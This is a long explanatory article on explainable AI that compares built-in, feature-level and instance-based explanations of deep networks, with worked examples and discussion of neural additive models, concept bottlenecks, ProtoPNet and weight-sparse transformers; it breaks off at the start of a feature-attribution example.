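# Built-in, feature-level and instance-based explanations of deep learning models

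## What are the three ways of explaining a deep learning model?

Explainable artificial intelligence is machine learning research that tries to make a model's outputs understandable to people. Most of this research concerns deep neural networks, the models behind current systems for image recognition, translation and text generation, whose inner workings are hard to follow even for the people who build them. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviews more than 110 explanation methods for language processing alone. One common scheme sorts methods into three families. A model has built-in interpretability if its designers arranged the computation so that a person can read it as the explanation. Feature-level methods divide responsibility for a model's output among the parts of the input. Instance-based methods explain an output by pointing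 to whole examples, usually from the model's training data.

### What a trained network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It turns input numbers (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say) into an output, such as one score for each category the photograph might belong to. It does this through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step, for instance replacing a negative total with zero. The next layer does the same with the results. A "deep" network has many layers.

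To train a model, engineers collect examples, typically inputs paired with the right answers, start the weights at random values, and run an algorithm that adjusts them little by little until the outputs come close to the answers. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the finished model as f_θ(x), where θ stands for the weights and x = (x₁, …, x_d) for an input with d features. A feature is one part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a column of a table. Researchers also use the word for patterns that a network detects in its inner layers, but "internal features" is a less ambiguous name for those.

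*Understanding understanding* (2020) points out that one can write out a network's function and read every weight, and still only speculate about what the network does. The image classifier in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) has 124,098 trained parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The largest networks have trillions, according to *Language Models* (2023), a guide for lay readers. The classifier takes a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, and returns six scores. A person working through its parameters at one multiplication a second would need more than 34 hours for a single pass, and would end up with six scores but no explanation for them. The paper puts the weights into a prompt and asks a language model to work out what kind of images the network learned to classify. That this is a research problem suggests how little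 one can learn from the weights alone.

A deep learning model's training procedure is far easier to understand than the trained model. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) observes that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn how those lines work, but after training the network has millions of weights, which people understand much less well. Lyu and colleagues note that a copy of all the weights would be a perfectly accurate account of the model but useless to any audience. An explanation therefore has to leave out most of the computation, and the three families of explanation differ in what they keep.

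### Three questions about one output

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives a hypothetical example of a classifier for abusive tweets that wrongly associates exclamation marks and African American Vernacular English with toxicity. It marks the harmless message "yo! that's sick" as toxic.

A feature-level explanation identifies which parts of an input mattered. It is usually a feature attribution, which scores each feature by its contribution to one output. In the tweet here, "yo" and "!" might score high. An instance-based explanation identifies examples that the output rests on or resembles. It might return the training tweet "shut up!", leaving the reader to notice the exclamation mark. A built-in explanation shows how the model computes its outputs in general. This requires a model whose rule for toxicity people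 can read directly, and an ordinary deep network has no such readable rule.

### One regression, read three ways

A model with two weights is small enough to give an exact answer to all three questions. Take the formula y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and three training examples: A has the input (1, 0) and the label y = 3, B has (0, 1) and y = 1, and C has (1, 1) and y = 5. The method of least squares chooses the weights that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Setting the derivatives of that sum to zero gives two equations:

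2w₁ + w₂ = y_A + y_C = 8

w₁ + 2w₂ = y_B + y_C = 6

The solution is w₁ = 10/3 and w₂ = 4/3. These weights miss each label by 1/3, but no other pair fits better. For a new input, (2, 1), the model predicts 2 · 10/3 + 1 · 4/3 = 8.

The built-in explanation for the prediction of 8 is the model's two weights, which describe the model completely. Whatever the input, raising x₁ by one increases the prediction by 10/3, and raising x₂ by one increases it by 4/3.

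A feature-level explanation splits the prediction into contributions of 20/3 from x₁ and 4/3 from x₂. These contributions are measured relative to an input of zero and apply only to the input (2, 1). For the input (1, 2), they would be 10/3 and 8/3.

The reading by training example takes one more step. The prediction at (2, 1) is 2w₁ + w₂, which is the left side of the first equation, so it must equal y_A + y_C. Written out with all three labels, it is 1·3 + 0·1 + 1·5 = 8. The prediction rests on A and C in equal measure and not at all on the label of B. Yet B did help to set the weights. Raising its label by 3 would lower w₁ by 1 and raise w₂ by 2, and at (2, 1) the two changes happen to cancel. At (1, 2) the second equation applies, and the prediction of 6 rests on B and C instead. (Removing an example altogether is a different experiment from changing its label.)

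Even here, the weights are easy to misread. If x₁ is a length, recording it in centimetres instead of metres reduces its weight from 10/3 to 1/30 but leaves its contribution to the prediction at 20/3. For this reason, Du, Liu and Hu (2020), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, warn against reading weights as importance when the features have different scales. Weights also depend on which other features are in the model. In the example, refitting the model without x₂ changes w₁ to 4. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives a more realistic example, in which the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

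### Why a deep network has no such simple readings

The first two readings can fail even for a single unit of a network. Let its output be x₁ + x₂ − 2, or zero if that total is negative. Both weights are 1, but raising x₁ by one raises the output by one at (2, 1) and leaves it unchanged at (0, 0). Splitting the output by feature also fails. At (2, 1) the output is 1, and setting either feature to zero brings it down to 0, so each feature seems to account for the whole output and the two shares add up to 2. Dividing the output between the features requires a further rule, and people can reasonably disagree about which rule to use.

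A deep network stacks thousands or millions of such units, and the numbers passed between layers do not correspond to concepts people would recognise. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, attributes the opacity of deep models to these repeated non-linear transformations, whereas older models set weights on features people could interpret. Lipton notes that, as a result, an image model's map of the most important pixels may look very different after a single pixel changes.

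The reading by example worked because least squares has one solution, and a formula ties that solution to the labels. Training a deep network has no single solution and no such formula. *Understanding understanding* points out that different starting values, or the same examples in a different order, lead to different weights. There is no fixed row of coefficients like 1, 0, 1 to look up, so the coefficients have to be estimated.

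Even simple models are not always readable. Lipton's strictest test of transparency is whether a person could step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. A linear model with thousands of inputs or a very deep decision tree fails this test, while a compact network might pass. He adds that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of networks, and a weight on an input that nobody understands is not much help. Deep networks mostly work on raw inputs, whose meaning is clear.

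### Post-hoc, local, global, faithful

A post-hoc explanation is computed for a model that is already trained and was not designed to be readable. Papers define the timing slightly differently. *Toward computing attributions for dimensionality reduction techniques* places post-hoc methods after training, while Lyu and colleagues place them after the prediction. Feature-level and instance-based explanations of deep networks are mostly post-hoc.

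A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global one covers the model's behaviour in general. In the regression, the weights are global, while the split by feature and the split by example are local. But feature-level and instance-based explanations can also be global. Averaging feature scores over many inputs gives a global attribution, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) explains. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also lists global explanations by example, in which a few representative training examples stand for a whole class.

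Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Lyu and colleagues imagine a researcher who asks people which features they would rely on themselves, then presents their answers as the explanation of the model. Everybody would find this explanation convincing, but it would have nothing to do with the model. The three readings of the regression are faithful in a simple sense, since each reproduces the 8 exactly. Deep networks rarely allow such a check, and Lyu and colleagues find no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey of methods for brain images, suggests that built-in methods should be more faithful because they are part of the model's design, but this still needs to be tested for each model.

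"Interpretability" and "explainability" are the field's most general terms and its least settled. Du and colleagues treat them as synonyms, whereas *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) reserves "explainability" for feature-based methods and "interpretability" for understanding a model's internals.

### What "instance-based" can mean

An instance is simply one example, one row of the data, and the word turns up in several names that are easy to confuse.

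Some instance-based methods look for training examples that resemble the new input. Others, called training-data attribution methods, estimate how training examples changed the output. The values 1, 0, 1 in the regression example are estimates of this second kind. A search for similar examples could give a different result, because the training example nearest to (2, 1) in straight-line distance is C, at a distance of 1.

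Despite its name, "instance-wise" feature selection belongs to the feature-level family, because it selects the features that matter for each input separately. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) lists two well-known systems, INVASE (Instance-Wise Variable Selection) and L2X, and classes L2X as a local, post-hoc method that works on raw input features. For the input (2, 1), an instance-wise method might keep x₁ and discard x₂, whereas an instance-based method would return A and C. Usage also varies between papers. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) uses "instance explanation" for any local explanation, while *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) uses "instance-based" for models that make predictions by comparison with past cases.

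Counterfactual examples are inputs close to the one in question for which the model gives a different answer. If the regression decided on loans and approved every score of 7 or more, the applicant at (2, 1) would be approved, and (1.6, 1), with a score of about 6.7, would be a counterfactual. *SoK* (2023), a paper on fairness, interpretability and privacy, counts counterfactuals among example-based explanations because they are data points like any other. *Opening the Black-Box* (2024), a review of methods for satellite and aerial images, also groups them with similar cases from the training set, but Ma lists them separately. There is some reason to separate them, because the applicant at (1.6, 1) may never have been observed, and the comparison shows how much x₁ would have to change to alter the decision.

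### Where the division comes from

The threefold division seems to have grown out of two separate splits. The older one separates models that people can read from explanations that come afterwards. Lipton gave it an influential form in 2016, distinguishing transparency ("how does the model work?") from post-hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?"), though he called the line "not absolute". *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) credits Biran and Cotton with an equivalent division in 2017. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) calls the two sides model-based and post-hoc, and Du and colleagues call them intrinsic and post-hoc.

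Lipton's category of post-hoc explanations already included both maps of important pixels and explanations by example. For the latter he cited a 1999 proposal by Caruana and colleagues to show which other cases a trained model treats as most similar. Later work divided post-hoc methods along these lines, and by 2021 Pezeshkpour and colleagues described "two families of attribution methods", one for features and one for training instances. Combining this division with Lipton's gives three groups, which are built-in, feature-level and instance-based explanations. Lu comes close to this grouping in a single paragraph, which contrasts deep models with intrinsically interpretable ones such as decision trees, then divides the methods for deep models into feature attribution and instance attribution.

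Other papers use similar divisions. *Opening the Black-Box* has feature attribution, intrinsic explanations and contrastive examples, plus a fourth category for distillation, in which a simpler model imitates the complex one. *Competition analysis on the over-the-counter credit default swap market* (2020), a finance paper, sorts techniques by what they present to the user: model internals, statistics about features, or examples. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) each have one category for features and one for examples or training samples, but neither uses built-in explanation as the third. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than a dozen earlier surveys, most of which divide the field in their own way. No single review appears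 to have introduced built-in, feature-level and instance-based explanation together under those names, so the division is best treated as common usage.

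## How can a network be built so that its own computation is the explanation?

The two-weight regression is readable because each weight has one meaning and nothing else enters the prediction. Designers of readable networks try to keep both properties in models more flexible than a straight line by restricting the model before or during training. Neural additive models process each feature separately, concept bottleneck models pass all information through properties that people can name, and ProtoPNet compares pieces of an image with stored pieces of training images. More recently, researchers have trained small language models in which almost every weight is zero.

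### Neural additive models

A linear model multiplies each feature by a constant. A generalised additive model, an older statistical tool, replaces each constant with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

Here E[y] is the expected output, β is a constant, and each f_i depends on only one feature. The link function g puts the output on a scale where the features' contributions can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome, it converts a probability into log-odds, which can take any value. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) use a small neural network for each f_i and train the networks together.

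The explanation is a set of K graphs, one per feature. Anyone can work out a prediction by reading one height off each graph, adding the heights to β and applying the inverse link function to the total. The inside of each small network is as hard to interpret as that of any other network, but its graph shows its full input-output behaviour because it takes only one number as input.

Adding 5 to every value of f₁ and subtracting 5 from every value of f₂ would change both graphs without changing any prediction, so the graphs need a convention for their vertical position. Agarwal and colleagues shift each curve until its average over the training data is zero. A height above zero then means that the feature raises the prediction compared with the average case.

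The design was compared with other models on four datasets. Two of the tasks use AUC, where higher is better and 1 is perfect. The other two use root mean square error (RMSE), the typical size of an error, so lower is better.

| Task | Linear or logistic regression | Neural additive model | Ordinary deep network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in intensive care (AUC) | 0.791 | 0.830 | 0.832 | 0.844 |
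| Financial fraud (AUC) | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Credit scores (RMSE) | 4.344 | 3.490 | 3.324 | 3.345 |
| California house prices (RMSE) | 0.728 | 0.562 | 0.492 | 0.532 |

The additive model roughly matches the deep network on the first two tasks. Its error is 5% larger than the network's on credit scores and 14% larger on house prices, where it still closes about 70% of the gap in error between linear regression and the deep network.

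For the credit data, a short list of contributions explains an applicant's score. A long credit history raised one applicant's score, while frequent use of credit and a heavy instalment burden lowered another's. For house prices, the graph for median income rises in a nearly straight line, and the graph for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles.

The longitude graph also suggests why the model loses accuracy. Redding lies about 300 kilometres north of San Francisco on almost the same longitude, so the model must give houses in both cities the same contribution from longitude. It can correct for this through latitude, but only by an amount that applies to every other house at that latitude. More generally, an additive model cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. If F(x₁, x₂) is a sum of one-feature functions, then F(2, 2)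 − F(2, 0) − F(0, 2) + F(0, 0) must be zero, because every term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The single network unit from earlier, which outputs x₁ + x₂ − 2 or zero if that is negative, gives 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2, so no choice of curves can reproduce it.

An exact account of the model can still mislead people about the world. Small networks tend to learn smooth curves, so Agarwal and colleagues designed a unit that learns sharp jumps more easily. It computes h(x) = f(e^w · (x − b)), where f is the unit's usual non-linear step and b shifts the input, so a weight of 4 produces a slope of about 55. On the intensive-care data, models with and without these units had almost the same AUC (about 0.829), but those with them learned jumpier curves. A doctor would see two different relationships between a measurement and the risk of death, and could not choose between them on accuracy.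 Correlated features cause a similar problem, as they do for the weights of a linear model, because the model can split an effect between them in many ways.

Some of the design's other limits seem easier to fix. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning with an Ensemble of Gradient Boosting Machines* (2020), the small networks may overfit when data are scarce, and shrinking them to prevent this can leave them unable to learn the right curve. Thielmann and Kneib (2023), in *Neural Additive Models for Location Scale and Shape*, extend the design to predict properties of the outcome's distribution other than its average. But every version needs features that mean something to the reader. A separate graph for each pixel of a photograph would show the network's computation exactly but wouldn't help the reader understand it.

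### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, deal with images by placing a layer of named concepts between the pixels and the label. Their main example is a knee X-ray. The model scores ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then computes the severity of arthritis from those ten scores alone. In symbols, the prediction is

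ŷ = f(g(x))

where g turns the image x into k concept scores ĉ = g(x), and f turns the scores into a label. The training data must include the right concept values c as well as the label y for each image. Koh and colleagues train the two parts in three ways:

- In independent training, f learns from the true concepts, while g separately learns to predict the concepts from the image.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included.
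- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising the sum over training examples of L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j).

L_Y measures the error on the label, L_C measures the error on one concept, and λ sets the weight of the concept errors. When λ is close to zero, the result is an ordinary network whose middle layer happens to have k units.

The X-ray experiment used 36,369 data points and a severity scale from 0 to 3. The joint and sequential models had an RMSE of 0.418, slightly better than the ordinary network's 0.441. A second experiment used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour as concepts. The ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, the joint model 19.9%, and the independent and sequential models about 24%.

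These comparisons slightly favor the bottleneck, because the ordinary networks were not trained on the concept labels. Koh and colleagues also trained networks that predicted the concepts as a side task but could predict the label without relying on them. These networks had an error of 0.425 on the X-rays and 16.2% on the birds. So on the birds, training on the concepts improved accuracy, but requiring the network to predict the label from the concepts alone reduced it.

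The user sees a list of concept scores and can change them. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can correct that score and see how the predicted severity changes. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also improved the bird results, but there they assumed that the expert never makes mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

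This kind of correction changes the model's estimate of a concept, not the patient's condition. Koh and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which swelling is strongly correlated with arthritis but does not cause it. Correcting the swelling score could improve the prediction, even though reducing the swelling would not treat the arthritis.

Users can inspect only the second half of the model this way, and even that half may not be simple. For the birds, f was a single linear layer, which still has 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights. For the X-rays, it was a three-layer network, so a user can learn how it behaves by changing concepts but can't read it directly. When Koh and colleagues replaced that network with a linear layer, corrections became less effective, and they could not explain why.

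### Leakage through the concept scores

The most serious criticism is that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts. Suppose two species both have black wings, so the correct "black wing" score is 1 for both. Joint training might lead g to output 0.95 for one species and 0.85 for the other. A person would read both scores as "yes", and both would count as correct in a test of concept accuracy. But f can separate the species perfectly by checking whether the score exceeds 0.9. An explanation that credits the decision to black wings would then be false, because f relies on the difference between the scores, which encodes the species.

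Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that learned concept scores contain such extra information and that the obvious remedies do not fully remove it. The results of Koh and colleagues fit this finding. On the birds, joint training cut the error from 24% to 19.9% by letting the model adjust its concepts to suit the label. Leakage would produce this improvement, though joint training could help in other ways too. On the X-rays, a joint model with a very low λ had concept scores that matched the real concepts less well, and correcting them made its predictions slightly worse. Correcting the scores should have helped if they meant what their names suggest, so f may rely on something else in them.

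Another criticism concerns g, the half that takes the image as input. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) used feature attribution and found that the pixels the concept scores depended on did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. A model may score "bone spur" correctly because bone spurs tend to occur alongside another sign of disease. The concept's name would then describe the training label and not what the network detects. Koh and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, warning that high concept accuracy on a skewed test set can hide false correlations.

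Independent training is the simplest repair for leakage. Since f learns only from true values of 0 and 1, it cannot learn to use extra information encoded in the decimals of the concept scores. Independently trained models also responded best to corrections in the experiments of Koh and colleagues, but on the bird data they were about four percentage points less accurate than jointly trained ones. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the lost accuracy partly to incomplete lists of concepts. They restrict concepts to yes-or-no values and add a separate channel for whatever the list leaves out. This makes it clear that the list is incomplete, which seems better than hiding the missing information in the scores. But Koh and colleagues had already noted that such a channel may carry information about the same concept that a user is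 trying to correct.

### ProtoPNet

Concept labels take a lot of work to collect, and for many tasks nobody has a good list of concepts. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposes a network, ProtoPNet, that needs only ordinary image labels. It classifies a bird by finding parts of the picture that resemble its prototypes, which are stored parts of training pictures.

An ordinary image network first converts the picture into a 7 by 7 grid, in which each cell (or patch) holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each prototype is a list of the same length. For every prototype p, the network finds the patch z closest to it and computes a similarity score:

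s(p) = max over patches z of log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)]

Here ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance between the lists z and p, and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when they are identical. The score rises as the distance shrinks. In an example with a clay-coloured sparrow, the head prototype for the correct species scored 3.954 and the one for Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. A final layer multiplies the similarity scores by weights and adds them up for each species.

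Chen and colleagues train the network in three stages. They first adjust the image network and the prototypes together, with penalties that pull each training image towards a prototype of its own class and push it away from those of other classes. During this stage, each prototype has a weight of +1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others. They then replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training image of the same class, so that it can be shown as an image. Finally, they adjust the last layer and drive most of the negative weights towards zero, because "it is not a sparrow, so it may be a woodpecker" is a poor explanation.

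Chen and colleagues built six versions of ProtoPNet, each on a different standard image network, using photos of the same 200 bird species cropped to the bird. ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 2.9 percentage points above that of the ordinary network (78.0% against 75.1%) to 3.5 points below it (78.0% against 81.5%). Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best models of the time. However, each network has ten prototypes per species, so the combined explanation draws on 30 for every species considered.

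The explanation for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker matches the bird's head to a head in one training image (similarity 6.499) and its wing to a wing in another (4.392), with boxes marking the matching regions. Chen and colleagues contrast this with attention-based image models, which highlight a region without showing what it resembles. They also stress that the network uses these similarities to classify the image, whereas a post-hoc explanation would be a guess at how the network did so.

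That is true of the similarity scores, but not necessarily of the pictures. The network measures distance between lists of numbers computed by an ordinary deep network, and nothing in the design ensures that patches close by that measure look alike to people. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed this in two experiments in *This Looks Like That... Does It?*. In one, changes to images that a person would hardly notice made the network match part of a bird with something quite unlike it. In the other, traces of JPEG compression, which is present in most photographs on the internet, could distort the similarities. To place the boxes, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 by 7 grid to the size of the picture. This assumes that each cell describes only the square beneath it, but in a deep network a cell can depend on pixels far outside that square.

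Later work has tried to say what a match consists of. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a post-hoc step that estimates how much colour, shape, texture and similar properties matter to each prototype. A user would then learn, for example, that two heads match because of their colour and not their shape. This is helpful, but the need for the extra step shows that the built-in explanation was incomplete. *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022) describes two variants that change the prototypes themselves, one by allowing larger rectangular patches and the other by letting prototypes vary in position and size. It also proposes a design that separates the explanation from feature extraction to protect accuracy. None of these changes by itself ensures that the parts a network scores as similar will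 look similar to a person.

### Should high-stakes decisions use only readable models?

Cynthia Rudin, one of ProtoPNet's designers, made the best-known case for this family of models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always agreed with the model would be an equivalent model that people could read, making the original unnecessary. In a parole hearing or a hospital, a person affected by the decision cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong in their case.

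The usual reply is that readable models are less accurate, so refusing to use opaque ones would also harm people. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey by Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), presents this trade-off as a general tendency, with rule lists and linear models at one end and deep networks at the other, but adds that simple models do well on simple problems. Rudin regards the trade-off as largely a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. One of her examples is that a few rules based on age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. She expects such results because, when many different models fit a dataset almost equally well, some of them are likely to be simple.

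The results of Agarwal and colleagues support her on some datasets but not others. For fraud detection, plain logistic regression came within 0.003 of the deep network, which is less than the variation between test runs. For house prices, the best readable models they tested did clearly worse than the deep network. The size of the trade-off seems to depend on how much interactions matter in the data. A developer can measure it by training both kinds of model before choosing.

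For images, the evidence is harder to interpret because the readable designs contain large unreadable parts. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, a doctoral thesis, reports self-explaining designs that keep most of the original network in order to maintain or improve its performance. ProtoPNet and concept bottleneck models also keep most of a standard image network, so it would be surprising if any of these designs lost much accuracy. Their results show that adding a readable final stage sacrifices little accuracy, but not that a fully readable image model would be as accurate as an ordinary one. Rudin's objection to unfaithful explanations also applies to the opaque stage of her own design, ProtoPNet.

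Bottleneck models can also cope better with changes in the data, a benefit that accuracy on familiar data doesn't measure. Koh and colleagues placed each bird species on its own type of background during training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network had an error of 62.7%, compared with about 48% for the joint and independent bottleneck models. Concepts such as wing colour occur in many species, and therefore on many backgrounds, so the background was less useful for predicting them. Koh and colleagues do not expect every set of concepts to give this protection.

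### Language models with mostly zero weights

Language models pose a harder problem, since nobody can list in advance all the concepts a model might need to continue a text. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restrict the connections between units instead. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes information between them through components called attention heads. In an ordinary transformer, each unit reads from and writes to many others and tends to take part in several unrelated concepts. Gao and colleagues force most weights to zero, which leaves each unit with only a few connections and makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many units.

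One study trained small models on Python code. After every training step, it kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, lowering the number kept as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

To see whether this made the models readable, they wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of units and connections) that could do the task by itself. They froze every unit outside the circuit at its average value and required the circuit to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

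The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. An early layer computes two signals at the opening mark. The first is positive for any quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the text is about to end, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second forward, which determines the closing mark. A person can follow and check this complete procedure.

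Another circuit decides how many brackets should close a list. It detects nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new error in the full model is much better evidence for an explanation than fitting the examples used to find it.

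### What later tests of sparse models found

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits in most comparisons, although on one of three tasks the advantage was small and some sparse models had none. He then tested whether the search could find things that were not there, using a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The real version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 units.

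His other results are more worrying. Some units had different roles in the extracted circuit and the full model. In a task where a pronoun had to match the gender of the first of two names, he searched for circuits using only sentences in which the names had opposite genders. Many of the circuits failed completely on sentences with two names of the same gender, whereas the full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81%. These circuits apparently used a shortcut that the full model did not, such as choosing the opposite of the second name's gender.

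Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. His version set removed units to zero instead of their averages. This usually gave smaller circuits, but in hindsight he says it may have made them less faithful. His criticism therefore applies less directly to the circuits of Gao and colleagues, who also checked some of theirs by hand. In a comment on the post, another researcher suggests removing many different sets of units, chosen at random or to make the circuit fail, since a circuit that works only because certain errors cancel out should fail in most of these tests.

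In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examine one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They delete a weight, note where in a body of text the model's predictions change, and have a language model write a short rule describing those places. The rule counts only if it also works on new text. For one weight, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from". By their strictest test, 15.0% of the non-zero weights in the model of Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in Drori's sparse model had a reliable rule, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

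Sparse training seems to make individual weights more meaningful, but most of the remaining weights still have no short description of this kind. The true share that can be described this way could be higher, because the rules could refer only to nearby words and not to meaning. But even when a rule fits, it describes when a weight matters, not what it does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count the zero weights as trivially interpretable, which makes the overall interpretable share look much higher but explains little about how the model works.

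A small circuit may also be only one of several routes to the same answer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the circuits reproduced at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave to its chosen word. But for some prompts, deleting the circuit left much of that probability in place, which suggests that the model had another route. Such a circuit correctly describes something the model can do, but does not fully explain why it gave the answer.

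The drawback of sparsity is extra computation more than lost accuracy. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They propose using sparse models to study small systems, or to imitate an ordinary model on a narrow but important range of behaviour. In an early trial, they linked a sparse model to an ordinary one, changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, and transferred the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. This is promising, but it makes the sparse model a post-hoc explanation of the ordinary one, so the usual questions about faithfulness apply.

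### What built-in explanations cover, and how they fail

A built-in explanation covers the part of a model's computation that its design makes readable. That part is the whole computation in a neural additive model, the step from concepts to label in a concept bottleneck model, and the step from similarities to class in ProtoPNet. Sparse transformers have no fixed boundary between readable and unreadable computation, and people currently understand them one small task at a time.

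All of these designs require control over training. A hospital that buys a finished diagnostic model, or a researcher who can only send questions to a commercial language model, cannot add a bottleneck. Concept bottlenecks also require someone to label the concepts. The labeling may be worth the effort in medicine, where Koh and colleagues found that a bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the X-rays did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them.

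The explanation is faithful only if its units mean what people take them to mean and carry all the information the model uses. Leakage violates the second condition, since a score labelled "black wing" also carries information about the species. ProtoPNet's similarity scores carry everything that reaches its final layer, but they may not mean "looks like" as a person would understand it.

Both conditions are testable, which is probably the family's greatest advantage. If a bottleneck model gives different labels to two images with identical yes-or-no concepts, something besides the concepts affects the label. If a change that people cannot see alters which prototype an image matches, the match is not based on appearance. A proposed circuit is wrong, or at least incomplete, if the full model doesn't behave as the circuit implies on new inputs. A neural additive model's graphs show its computation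 exactly, but the relationships in them may not hold in the world, and checking that takes new data or someone who knows the subject.

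## How do feature-level methods divide a prediction among the inputs?

A hospital that has bought a finished diagnostic model cannot rebuild it around readable concepts, but its doctors may still want to know which parts of an X-ray led to a particular score. Feature-level methods can give an answer without changing the model, most of them by producing feature attributions.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution for a model F and an input x, relative to a baseline x′, as a vector (a₁, …, a_n) in which a_i is the contribution of feature x_i to the output F(x). The baseline is an input that represents the absence of every feature. It might be a black image for photographs or a set of all-zero word vectors for text.

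This definition does not say what a contribution is, and the output alone does not determine the scores. If the scores must add up to F(x) − F(x′), that gives only one equation, but the small image classifier described earlier takes 3,072 numbers as input and so needs 3,072 scores. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a system has infinitely many solutions. Each method adds its own rule to get a single solution.

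In a linear model, most of these rules lead to the same scores, w_i · (x_i − x′_i), which is how the two-weight regression gave 20/3 and 4/3. They disagree once the model is not linear. A small function is enough to show this:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

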